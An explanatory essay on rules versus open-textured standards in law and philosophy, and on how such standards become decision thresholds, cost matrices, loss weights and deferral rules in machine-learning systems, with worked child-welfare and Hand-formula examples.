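# Turning open-textured ethical standards into numeric thresholds and loss weights

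## What is an open-textured standard, and how does it differ from a rule?

In legal theory, a rule is a norm that has most of its content before any case arises, and a standard is a norm that gets most of its content when somebody applies it. "Do not exceed 55 miles per hour" is a rule, and "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Both aim to keep roads safe without making journeys too slow, but they differ in who decides how fast is too fast, and when. A legislature sets the 55 limit in advance, and a police officer needs only a radar gun to apply it. Under the reasonable-speed standard, the driver decides on the road, given the weather, and a court may decide again months later.

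Law and everyday ethics rely heavily on standards such as reasonable care, proportionate force and a fair price. Computers need something more definite, so developers who want an artificial intelligence (AI) system to respect a standard usually end up expressing it in numbers. Lawyers and philosophers were debating similar moves from open phrases to fixed limits long before AI systems existed, and most of the useful distinctions come from them.

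Some actual traffic laws set a standard for speed. The Iowa code of 1954, at issue in *State v. Coppes*, required motorists to drive at a "careful and prudent speed" that was "reasonable and proper", with due regard to traffic, the surface and width of the highway and other conditions. The defence objected that people could not tell from this wording what conduct would make them criminals. By the late 1950s all but five American states had a similar general prohibition, often alongside numeric limits. Montana had no numeric daytime limit for cars for part of the 1990s.

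The line between rules and standards is blurry. Clermont (2020), in *Rules, Standards, and Such*, finds that theorists don't agree on which dimension separates the two, or where on it to draw the line. The US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure illustrate the range. One provision lets anyone who is "at least 18 years old and not a party" serve court papers, another bars requests for evidence that are "unreasonably cumulative", and most of the rest fall somewhere between. Clermont proposes defining a rule as a checklist of yes/no conditions and a standard as a norm that requires the person applying it to place the case on one or more scales. That sorts the two speed norms the same way, since "over 55?" has a yes or no answer, while visibility, traffic and urgency are matters of degree. The definition by timing has the advantage of drawing attention to the person who supplies the content.

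A rule does not have to contain a number, as "no vehicles in the park" shows. A number can also be used in applying a standard, as when a court treats driving at 70 miles per hour as rebuttable evidence that the driver's speed was unreasonable.

### Open texture

The phrase "open texture" comes from the philosophy of language. Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle, used it in a 1945 paper, *Verifiability*, to attack the doctrine that a statement's meaning is the method of verifying it. His German term was *Porosität der Begriffe* (porosity of concepts), and William Kneale suggested the English one, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023).

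Waismann imagines someone finding a cat in the next room that later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't determine whether the creature is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. The same problem could arise with gold, even though chemists can define it by its spectrum, because a substance might pass every test for gold and also emit a new sort of radiation. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say that a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether P applies to *a*.

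Open texture concerns possible cases, so a word can have it and cause no trouble for centuries. "Mother" was like that until reproductive medicine made it possible for different women to produce the ovum, carry the foetus and rear the child. Shapiro and Roberts point out that speakers who meet such a case can decide it one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". In each case they are deciding how to use words, not discovering what "mother" meant all along.

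Waismann's argument has critics. Many philosophers hold that "gold" names whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples, so science will determine whether a strange specimen is gold, and the term was never open-textured. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects instead that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about what anyone can know. Neither objection has much force for words like "vehicle" or "reasonable", since no science tries to discover what a vehicle really is.

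The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the phrase into law. In a 1958 exchange with Lon Fuller in the *Harvard Law Review*, Hart had used an imaginary ban on vehicles in a park to show that a rule has a core of clear applications, such as an ordinary car, and a penumbra of doubtful ones, such as bicycles and roller skates. In *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) gave two reasons why legislators should not aim, even as an ideal, for a rule so detailed that no doubtful case remains.

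One is ignorance of fact, since nobody can list every combination of circumstances that the future will bring. Hart called the other, which follows from the first, "relative indeterminacy of aim". The people who banned vehicles had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and they had decided that quiet in the park was worth excluding them. They had not thought about a child's electric toy car, so they had not decided whether some quiet should give way to the child's pleasure. A judge therefore cannot settle the question by consulting their intention. When the toy car arrives, somebody has to choose between the two interests, and that choice makes the original aim more definite.

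Scholars dispute whether Hart and Waismann meant the same thing by open texture. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that they did not, and that Hart's idea is closer to what lawyers ordinarily discuss as vagueness. This matters in practice because more precise drafting can fix vagueness but not a gap that nobody has noticed. Even the 55 limit has such gaps, in the words around the number. If a person sleeps in the back seat while an automated system steers at 60, it is not obvious that anybody in the car was driving.

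### Vagueness, value judgements and exceptions

Discussions of standards tend to run open texture together with three other things, and a number affects each of them differently.

Vagueness is the lack of a sharp boundary. If 50 miles per hour is reasonable on a clear, dry road, then so is 50.1. A speed of 120 is plainly unreasonable, but no single increase of a tenth seems to make a reasonable speed unreasonable. A numeric limit removes this vagueness. Waismann observed that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness, and Shapiro and Roberts give the example of people agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres tall. Vagueness is also different from generality. "Any speed up to 55" is general because it covers many speeds, but it has no borderline cases. In *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, Lanius thinks that most arguments for the value of vagueness in law succeed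 only by confusing it with generality, but that vagueness still has some function of its own.

"Reasonable" is vague, but it is also evaluative, which means that applying it takes a value judgement. Suppose two people watch a car pass a school at 30 miles per hour. They agree about the speed, the visibility, the number of children and the chance of an accident, but only one of them calls the speed reasonable. They may disagree about how much delay to drivers is justified to reduce the risk to children. Drafters who replace the word with "25 miles per hour" make that judgement themselves, for every driver who will pass the school.

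Defeasibility is different from both vagueness and open texture. A norm is defeasible if it holds in normal cases but is open to exceptions that nobody can list in full beforehand. A driver doing 70 in a 55 zone with a passenger bleeding to death has certainly exceeded the limit, so the only question is whether the limit should bind in that case. Hart wrote, "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." His example was the duty to keep a promise to visit a friend, which is real even though it gives way if someone else falls dangerously ill.

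Hart took this to be true of legal rules in general. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, replies that it is true of some rules in some legal systems but is not essential to being a rule. A legal system could forbid its judges to add exceptions, and its speed limit would then apply even to the driver with the bleeding passenger. Schauer seems right as a matter of logic, so a numeric limit stays defeasible only as long as some person or procedure has the power to make exceptions. Writing exceptions into the text covers the cases the drafters thought of, but may count against exceptions in other cases. Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, discusses the old legal maxim that one can infer a rule from the exceptions to it. By that reasoning, an exemption for ambulances is some evidence that private cars have none.

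### When the rule and its purpose come apart

In 1958, Fuller answered Hart by asking whether the rule against vehicles in the park would stop a group of patriots from mounting a military truck there on a pedestal as a war memorial. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller took Hart to believe that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes the core of a rule. A truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, yet a truck on a pedestal makes no noise and runs nobody over. Fuller concluded that the language of a rule could never by itself determine a legal outcome. One example is weak support for such a strong claim, and the language of a 55 mph speed limit settles a good deal for most drivers. The example does show that a rule can be over-inclusive, covering cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover.

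The opposite fault is under-inclusion, where a rule leaves out cases that its purpose gives reason to cover. Somebody who drives at 50 in dense fog complies with the 55 limit but endangers everyone on the road. The reasonable-speed standard catches that driver and, in principle, permits driving at 60 on an empty, dry, straight road at noon, which is the speed limit's equivalent of the memorial. In practice, it does so only if drivers and judges make good judgments and agree with one another.

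Hart described what goes wrong when officials ignore this. They pick out features of the plain case and treat them as necessary and sufficient for the rule to apply, whatever else may be present, and so settle future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". Their decisions become more predictable, but they have to accept results they would have rejected had they seen the case. Hart still thought legal systems need rules that people can apply to themselves without asking an official, but they also need to leave some issues open until a case raises them. The balance between these needs varies between legal systems and within the same system over time.

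### What rules and standards cost

The best-known account of how to choose between rules and standards is economic. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defined the distinction by timing, as above, and then examined who bears which costs. Lawmakers bear the cost of working out a norm's content. Individuals bear the cost of finding out what it requires of them, by reading it, thinking about it or hiring a lawyer. Courts and enforcers bear the cost of applying it. A rule costs more to make, because somebody has to study roads, cars and accidents before choosing a speed limit of 55, while a standard costs more to apply, because each driver and each court has to repeat part of that study.

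A simple version of the argument fits in one line. Let a rule cost R to make and r each time anyone applies it, and let a standard cost S to make and s to apply, where R is larger than S and s is larger than r. Over n applications the rule costs R + nr and the standard S + ns, so the rule is cheaper when

n > (R − S) / (s − r).

Suppose that fixing a limit costs a million dollars more than enacting the word "reasonable", and that each traffic case costs 200 dollars more to decide under the standard. The rule then pays for itself after 5,000 cases, which a busy state would soon reach. A rule for a kind of accident that happens once in twenty years might never pay for itself, and a legislature that wrote one for every such accident would waste most of its work. The saving depends on how often *similar* cases recur, and a common type of conduct may vary so much that hardly any two instances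 could share a rule. Clermont also reports that the economics generally favour rules for recurring situations, but doubts that any rule exists for choosing between rules and standards, because too many other considerations bear on the choice.

Kaplow also warned against blaming over-inclusion and under-inclusion on rules as such. A rule can be as detailed as its drafters can afford to make it, such as a speed limit of 55 when dry, 45 in rain and 30 in fog. A judge applying a standard may look at only two or three facts for lack of time or evidence. On this view, both errors come from simplicity, and either a rule or a standard can be kept simple to save money. This corrects the usual account, and it is why some legal scholars expect cheap data and computing to dissolve the distinction altogether. But while drafters with more money can add clauses for the cases they imagine, the money doesn't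 tell them what they would want in a case that hasn't occurred to them, such as Hart's toy car.

Two legal philosophers see value in the effort of applying a standard, which the cost account treats purely as a burden. Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, discusses an Ohio "reasonable speed" statute that a court considered in 1917. He argues that such a law guides people by directing them to use their practical reason to work out what the circumstances call for, and that this respects their capacity as agents at least as much as a numeric limit would. Shiffrin (2010), in *Inducing Moral Deliberation*, goes further and argues that the fogginess of standards is sometimes a virtue, because people who cannot simply look up the answer have to think about what they owe to others.

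Waldron (2016) acknowledges in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* that words such as "reasonable" work best when there is good reason to expect that the people who apply them to their own conduct and the officials who later judge that conduct will reach the same answers. If a driver and a magistrate have very different ideas of a reasonable speed, the driver finds out what the law required only after being fined.

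### Reasonableness and proportionality

Rules suit some kinds of conduct better than others. According to Hart, the law can ban killing outright, instead of asking for "due respect for human life", because very few circumstances outweigh a death and most of the exceptions, such as self-defence, can be stated simply. When many factors compete and none dominates, a legislature can set a broad standard, such as a "fair rate" for an industry to charge, and have an agency investigate the industry, hear arguments and then write specific regulations. Or it can leave individuals to weigh the factors themselves, subject to correction by a court. As courts come to treat their own decisions as precedents, the standard becomes more specific and begins to resemble the agency's regulations.

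The standard of reasonable care, also called due care, is the leading example of leaving the weighing to individuals. Anglo-American courts use it in negligence cases, where one person's carelessness has injured another. As Hart describes it, the aim is for people to take precautions that will avert substantial harm without sacrificing too much of other respectable interests. Stopping, looking and listening at a road crossing ordinarily sacrifices almost nothing, but it sacrifices a great deal if the driver is taking a man who is bleeding to death to the hospital. Nobody can say in advance which interests will be at stake or how much of them a precaution will sacrifice, so the right balance between those interests and preventing harm can't be fixed beforehand.

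Proportionality requires that the harm done by an act not be excessive in relation to the good it serves. Constitutional courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries apply it in steps when a government restricts a right. They ask whether the measure helps advance a legitimate aim (suitability), whether a milder measure would serve the aim as well (necessity), and whether the burden is excessive next to the benefit. If a city bans vehicles from its park to keep it quiet, a court would ask whether the ban makes the park quieter, whether banning only motorcycles would do as much, and whether the extra quiet justifies keeping out a disabled visitor who can get there only by car. Evidence can largely settle the first two questions, but comparing burden with benefit requires the same kind of value judgement as the one about the school.

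A developer who wants a self-driving car to keep a reasonable speed is roughly in the position of Hart's agency, often without the inquiry and the hearing. The software has to produce some speed on every road, including roads nobody anticipated. So the developer may set a threshold, the score or probability at which the system switches from one action to another, such as braking once the estimated chance of a pedestrian ahead passes 2 percent. The developer may also set a cost matrix, a table that assigns a penalty to each combination of the system's action and the actual situation, or a loss weight, a number that sets how much one kind of error or one goal counts in training. With any of these, the developer decides in advance what the word "reasonable" left to the driver and the court. What do such numbers commit developers to, what do people gain and lose by them, and does a system that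 works from the words of the standard avoid the problem?

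## What does a threshold or a loss weight commit its author to?

Suppose a city wants its family support workers to visit any household where there is "reasonable cause for concern" about a child. It has bought a system that uses school, health and housing records to estimate the probability, p, that a child in a given household needs help. (The systems agencies have actually used are more complex.) The city can make two kinds of error. It can visit a household where no child needs help, which is a false positive, or fail to visit one where a child does, which is a false negative.

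### From costs to a threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the classic account of how to choose. The developer fills in a cost matrix, and the system takes the action with the lower expected cost, which is the cost of each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. The costs need not be money. They can be wasted time or the severity of an illness. Say the city decides that a miss is nine times as bad as a needless visit:

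| | Child does not need help | Child needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | 1 | 0 |
| No visit | 0 | 9 |

Leaving a family alone has an expected cost of 9p, and visiting has an expected cost of 1 − p. Visiting is therefore better when 9p is larger than 1 − p, which happens when p is above 0.10. If c_FP is the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative, the general rule is to act when

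p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The city should visit a family with a 12 percent chance of needing help, even though that family probably doesn't need it. Elkan's own example is a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction that is probably legitimate.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses assigned to the two errors, so losses of 100 and 900 give the same threshold as 1 and 9. A threshold t is therefore justified if a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless visit. A threshold of 0.2 makes sense if a miss is four times as bad, and 0.01 makes sense if it is 99 times as bad. At 0.9, a needless visit would have to be nine times as bad as a miss. Developers who chose their threshold by looking at a chart may never have thought about this exchange rate between the two harms, and may be appalled when they see it, but the system still acts as if they had chosen it. The Hand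 formula for negligence is a case of the same rule, and some lawyers interpret standards of proof in the same way.

Many developers choose no threshold at all. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, which implicitly means a threshold of 0.5, and that is right only if the two errors are equally bad. To see what this does, imagine that the city has 1,000 families with these scores:

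| Probability | Families | Families who need help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 700 | 14 |
| 0.15 | 200 | 30 |
| 0.40 | 80 | 32 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 16 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the city makes 20 visits, 4 of them needless, and misses 76 of the 92 families who need help. It classifies 92 percent of families correctly, and its loss, counting each missed family as 9 needless visits, is 4 + 76 × 9 = 688. With a threshold of 0.10, it makes 300 visits, 222 of them needless, and misses 14 families. Accuracy falls to 76 percent, but the loss also falls, to 348. A city that never visited anyone would be 91 percent accurate. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, makes the same point about cancer, where a model that classifies every patient as healthy can be very accurate but useless.

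The zeros in the matrix also need care, because a visit to a family in need takes a worker's afternoon and does some good. Elkan recommends measuring every entry from one baseline, such as the situation before the decision, because people who think only in terms of costs easily mix baselines. Suppose someone at the city reasons that missing a child costs 9 and finding one is worth 9, and so enters −9 for a needed visit. This counts the same harm twice, so the gap between visiting and not visiting a child in need becomes 18 and the threshold drops to 1/19, or about 0.05.

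How bad an error is can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent transaction loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of it. Refusing a transaction gains about $20 if it was fraudulent and loses about $20 if it was legitimate. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 transaction when the chance of fraud exceeds about 4 percent, and a $10 transaction when it exceeds about 40 percent. The city might think that missing a newborn is 19 times as bad as a needless visit, and missing a sixteen-year-old only 4 times as bad. It would then need thresholds of 0.05 and 0.20, and someone would have to justify the difference.

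### Putting the ratio into training

Developers can also build the ratio into the model itself. During training, a loss function scores the model's mistakes, and the training procedure adjusts the model to lower the total. A loss weight of 9 on families who need help makes each mistake about them count nine times in that total.

This has the same effect as putting nine copies of each of those families in the data. Take a group of families whose records look alike, of whom a share p need help. The model now meets 9p families in need for every 1 − p who are fine, so it learns to give them a score of

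q = 9p / (9p + 1 − p).

That score passes 0.5 when 9p is larger than 1 − p, which is again when p passes 0.10. A weight of 9 with a cut at 0.5 therefore picks out the same families as a cut at 0.10 with no weight. But the weighted scores are no longer probabilities. A family with a 40 percent chance of needing help gets a score of 0.86, which could badly mislead a support worker who reads it as a probability.

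If someone on the data team weights the positive cases by 9, and someone on the product team then lowers the cut-off to 0.10 for the same reason, the system will refer every family whose real probability is above 1/82. Together, they have made a miss count as 81 times as bad as a needless visit.

Developers can do the same thing by changing the mix of examples. Elkan proved a general formula for this, which in the city's case means keeping every family in need and one in nine of the others. Ling and Sheng (2008) write in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that doubling the share of positive cases in the data has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing one. A developer who "balances" a data set to make training easier has therefore also chosen a loss weight. If one family in ten needs help, making the two groups equal is the same as a weight of 9, and if one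 in a hundred does, it is the same as a weight of 99. Ling and Sheng suggest setting the costs this way when nobody knows them. This is convenient, but it treats missing a neglected child as worse when neglect is rarer, and it is hard to think of an ethical reason for that.

In practice the equivalence depends on how the model learns. Elkan argued that changing the mix of examples has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, and recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. This also lets people see the ratio and change it without retraining. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, includes a tool for tuning thresholds to stated gains and costs, and its documentation includes a worked example of a loan problem from Elkan's paper.

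### Sending doubtful cases to a person

The city could also have a social worker read the file before deciding. Computer scientists call this deferral, or a reject option, and the analysis goes back to C. K. Chow in 1970. Suppose that a review carries a loss of 0.5, half that of a needless visit, and that the social worker always gets the answer right. Review beats leaving the family alone when 9p is more than 0.5, which means p is above about 0.056. It beats an immediate visit when 1 − p is more than 0.5, which means p is below 0.5. The social worker therefore reviews families between those two figures. The upper figure matches the default threshold of 0.5 only by coincidence. If the loss from a review were 0.2, the range would run from about 0.02 to 0.8.

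*Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge* (Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) derives these cut-offs for a small model on a device that can pass hard cases to a larger model or a specialist. It also shows when deferral stops being worthwhile. For the city, this happens when each review carries a loss of 0.9 or more, because even the most doubtful family, at p = 0.10, has an expected loss of only 0.9 without one. If each review carries a loss of 0.5, deferring doubtful cases lowers the total loss across the 1,000 families from 348 to 270.

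Social workers make mistakes, and *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) accounts for this by making the cost of deferral the cost of the expert's errors plus a fixed fee. If the social worker gets one file in ten wrong, a review costs 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 for a family in need and 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 for any other. *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2008) gives a formula that allows the two costs to differ, and with these figures the range for review shrinks to between 0.07 and 0.22. Families at 0.40 would now get a visit without anyone reading their file first. A modest error rate therefore removes more than half of the range, and a developer who assumes a perfect reviewer will send reviewers far too many files.

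Handing over the whole decision can also waste the system's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a case in which a medical system has a patient's vital signs and a doctor has taken the patient's history. If the system either decides alone or leaves the decision to the doctor, nobody uses both. Similarly, the city's social worker may know that a grandmother has moved in, while the records show six missed clinic appointments, and a good decision needs both facts.

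With deferral, the open standard still applies to some families, since a social worker can ask whether there is reasonable cause for concern and not just whether a number is above 0.10. But the numbers still determine which families a social worker reviews. The 700 families at 0.02 are never reviewed, so if their scores are wrong the city may not find out. Moothedath and colleagues have their system send a small random share of the clear cases for a second opinion as well, because only a second opinion shows whether the system was right. The city could do the same with its low scores.

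### Several goals and hard limits

Guan, Zhang and colleagues object that developers usually do not know the costs of errors. With their method, in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), developers instead set hard limits on how many positive and how many negative cases the system may decline to decide. The paper compares this method with an earlier one that used one overall limit and treated the two errors as equally costly. On a data set about abalone, with the limit at 30 percent, the earlier method declined 73 percent of the rarer class, while the new one declined 28 percent.

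A limit can be easier to agree on than how much worse one error is than another, especially when the limit comes from a budget, but it still implies a ratio between them. Suppose the city can afford only 100 visits, so it visits the families with scores of 0.80 and 0.40 and stops before those at 0.15. It would make the same choices if it thought a miss was between 1.5 and 5.7 times as bad as a needless visit. If more families with high scores turn up next month, the same budget will imply a lower ratio, even though nobody has changed their mind about how bad either error is.

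The difference between limits and weights matters more when a system pursues several goals at once. The usual method is a weighted sum, which multiplies an option's score on each goal by that goal's weight and adds the results. Say the city scores three policies from 0 to 10 for child safety and for family privacy. Unannounced inspections score (10, 0), visits by appointment score (4, 4), and visiting only when a family asks scores (0, 10).

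Let w be the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on privacy. The three policies then score 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). One of the extreme policies always scores at least 5, because w and 1 − w cannot both be below one half. So no pair of weights selects visits by appointment, which score only 4. If a developer adjusts the weights in search of a compromise, the system jumps from one extreme to the other as w passes 0.5.

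Yet the city might sensibly prefer visits by appointment, since each of the other policies gives up one goal entirely. Tossing a coin between those two extremes would give an average of (5, 5), which is better on both goals than the (4, 4) of visits by appointment. That is a good argument for the coin toss if only the city-wide average matters, but not if every family is owed some safety and some privacy, because under the coin toss no family gets both. Choosing a weighted sum therefore means taking a side on whether only the average matters. A weighted sum can select some compromises, such as a policy scoring (6, 6), which would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6, but it can't select one that lies below the straight line between the extremes.

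If the city sets a hard limit of at least 3 on each goal, only visits by appointment qualify, with 4 on each. But the city would then also have to reject a policy that scores 10 on safety and 2.9 on privacy, giving up 6 points of safety to gain 1.1 points of privacy. If it sets the limits at 5, none of the three policies qualifies, and the system needs further instructions. Hard limits suit requirements that the city would not trade, such as never entering a home without consent or a court order. For most other requirements, they have the same faults as any simple rule.

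### What the numbers assume

Writing 9 in the matrix requires a cardinal scale, which ranks outcomes and measures how far apart they are. The city needs this scale to get a threshold of 0.10. Judging only that a miss is worse than a needless visit requires an ordinal scale, which ranks outcomes without measuring the distance between them, and would allow any threshold below 0.5.

A threshold or loss weight also requires a complete ranking, in which any two outcomes compare as better, worse or exactly equal. Many people could not say whether nine needless visits are worse than one missed child. If they thought the two were equally bad, they would have to judge ten visits worse, but they probably still couldn't decide. Some philosophers take this hesitation as a sign that the values are incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common unit. Others would say that people only find the comparison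 hard. The developer has to enter a number in either case, but if the values are incommensurable, no number is correct.

Another assumption is that the exchange rate stays constant. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, gave a counterexample in a 1956 paper, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Someone who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break should gladly bet $1 at even odds that it will hold. A person of moderate means should not bet $1,000 at the same odds. Similarly, the city's first fifty needless visits may be a minor nuisance, but by the five-thousandth, parents may have begun to avoid clinics for fear of being reported. A developer can let the penalty for each needless visit rise with the number of visits, but must then choose a whole curve instead of one number.

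Adding up costs also assumes that it doesn't matter how the errors combine or who suffers them. The 222 needless visits add up to the same total cost whether they are spread across the city or all fall on one housing estate. Five needless visits to one family count the same as one needless visit to each of five families, though the first looks a lot like harassment. Separate limits for each neighbourhood or family would help, but only if somebody thought to set them beforehand.

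The matrix also has only four cells, and every case has to fit one of them. If a worker finds no neglect but does find a grandmother with untreated dementia, the visit counts as needless. If a visit frightens a mother into fleeing with a child who did need help, it counts as a success, with a loss of 0. As with Hart's toy car, someone has to decide where the unforeseen case belongs, but the software assigns it to a cell before anyone has decided. The label "needs help" may also be a proxy, meaning that the training data records something narrower and measurable in its place, such as whether the agency opened a file.

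Finally, the threshold formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the families scored at 0.10 need help. Elkan reports that naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple and popular, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but still rank cases in roughly the right order. A developer can then find a suitable cut-off by trying several on past cases, but it stays suitable only while new cases resemble the old ones. In one test, Moothedath and colleagues used a model trained on chest scans to classify images of breast tissue. Its accuracy fell below 50 percent, and it misdiagnosed 38 percent of the cancerous tumours.

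Sometimes the evidence supports only a range, such as a p between 0.05 and 0.30 for a particular family. At the low end the city should leave the family alone, and at the high end it should visit. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed minimising the worst expected loss, which here means visiting, because the worst case is 0.95 with a visit and 2.7 without one. Jeffrey thought this too pessimistic as a general policy but right under some conditions, and admitted that nobody had specified those conditions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) holds that values are inescapable when uncertainty limits what society can know about the effects of its policies. Here, the city has to decide how cautious to be as well as how bad each error is.

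### Can the developer leave the values to someone else?

A developer might say that estimating probabilities is a technical job and that someone else should decide how to act on them. Philosophers of science argued about this division of labour in the 1950s.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to make value judgments because their job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A scientist should want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable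 chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. This may be good enough for a veterinarian vaccinating a monkey, but not for a physician vaccinating a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will be wrong for one of them, and always using the stricter standard makes the scientist wrong for the veterinarian. It is better to give both of them the probability and let each supply the utilities, the numbers for how good or bad the outcomes would be.

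Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that to report a probability of 0.97 is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.97, so the scientist still makes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. Jeffrey's position seems stronger, since a reader given a probability rather than a verdict can still decide how much evidence is enough. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. For instance, if a city's dashboard shows families in red, amber or green, somebody has chosen two thresholds, even if a person makes every final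 decision.

Jeffrey's reply does not excuse the developer of a system that acts. Jeffrey contrasted betting on the ice, where one can adjust the stake to one's confidence, with skating on it, where "one cannot arrange to fall in only part way". The city likewise cannot send a family 12 percent of a visit. Once the software makes referrals by itself, its developer is in the position of the physician, who by Jeffrey's account has to supply utilities. A company that sells two cities the same system with the same threshold settles the question once for users with different things at stake, which Jeffrey told scientists not to do.

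Researchers make the same judgement when they decide how far to trust a type of system. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Rudner's argument to a challenge in which models did poorly at predicting people's life outcomes. If readers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, policies may be less effective than they could be. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money and harm the people they meant to help.

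It is less clear how far values shape the model itself. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg (2025) thinks that some arguments that values are everywhere in learning algorithms are too hasty, because many design choices have good reasons that are only about getting the right answer, but still concludes that applying those reasons inevitably involves other value judgements.

The company could follow Jeffrey's advice by supplying only probabilities and letting each city set its own threshold. Karaca argues that this division does not hold in machine learning, because developers decide during training how heavily to penalize each kind of error, and different penalties produce different models from the same data. A bank that cares most about security will get a different lending model from one that is keen to take risks. Karaca accepts, however, that social values play no part in measuring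 how well a finished model fits its test data.

Karaca's objection is weaker than it seems for a yes-or-no decision like the city's, because the company can follow Elkan and leave the costs out of training. Even if the company used a weight of 9, anyone who knows the weight can recover the original probability from the score q with p = q / (q + 9(1 − q)), provided that the model learned its scores well. The objection is stronger against models built for particular thresholds. Grandvalet and colleagues designed a loss function that makes estimates accurate only near the two cut-offs for deferral, where accuracy affects the decision. This is efficient, but if the company trains a model this way for cut-offs of 0.056 and 0.5, a city that would rather use 0.2 cannot rely on the scores there and will need a new model.

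## Can reasonable care be written as a formula?

The best-known attempt to write reasonable care as a formula comes from a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C*, carrying flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges outside it. A tug, the *Carroll*, came to collect a barge from the next pier. Two men from the tug adjusted the ropes that held the *Anna C* and threw off a line that was in the tug's way. Soon afterwards the ropes gave way, and all six barges drifted downriver until the *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps were nearby and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, the attendant who should have been on board, had left the afternoon before.

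The barge's owner wanted compensation from the companies behind the tug, which replied that the owner had been careless too. The appeal came before Learned Hand, a federal judge in New York. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand went through a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule in them. Hand's own court had blamed an owner whose bargee went ashore for breakfast while dock workers were casting off the vessel's lines, but in another case it had excused an owner whose bargee was away for the night when a storm came up. Hand thought that no general rule was possible, because an owner's duty depends on three things that change from case to case: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

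B < P × L.

Hand offered the algebra tentatively, saying it "possibly" brought the idea into relief, and he reasoned in words without putting in any figures. The danger is greater in a storm, or in a crowded harbour where tugs keep shifting the barges about. But Hand also wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so the burden includes a person's freedom as well as a wage. He left open whether a bargee had to be aboard at night, where custom might settle the matter. The court held only that in a busy wartime harbour it was fair to require a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had some excuse. The bargee in this case had invented a story, which the court took as evidence that he had no excuse. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking, but none of the damage from the collision.

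### Working the formula with numbers

Suppose a bargee costs $20 a day, the barge is worth $15,000 and the flour is worth $25,000. On a day like the one in question, an unattended barge has a 6 in 10,000 chance of sinking, and a barge with a bargee aboard has none. Then PL is 0.0006 × $40,000, or $24. That is more than the $20 a bargee costs, so it was careless to leave the barge unattended.

This is the threshold rule from the city's family visits in another form. Dividing both sides by L shows that the owner needs a bargee whenever P is above B/L, which is 20/40,000, or 0.0005. The costs of the two errors give the same figure. An unneeded bargee costs B. Going without one on the day the barge sinks costs L − B, because the owner loses L but saves the wage. These costs add up to L, and the threshold is the first cost divided by that sum, or B/L.

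Small changes to the example reverse the verdict:

| Change to the example | P × L | Was the owner careless? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $24.00 | Yes |
| P and L are each 10 percent lower | $19.44 | No |
| A bargee could save only three barges in four | $18.00 | No |
| Only the flour counts as a loss | $15.00 | No |
| A storm is coming, and P is 1 in 100 | $400.00 | Yes |

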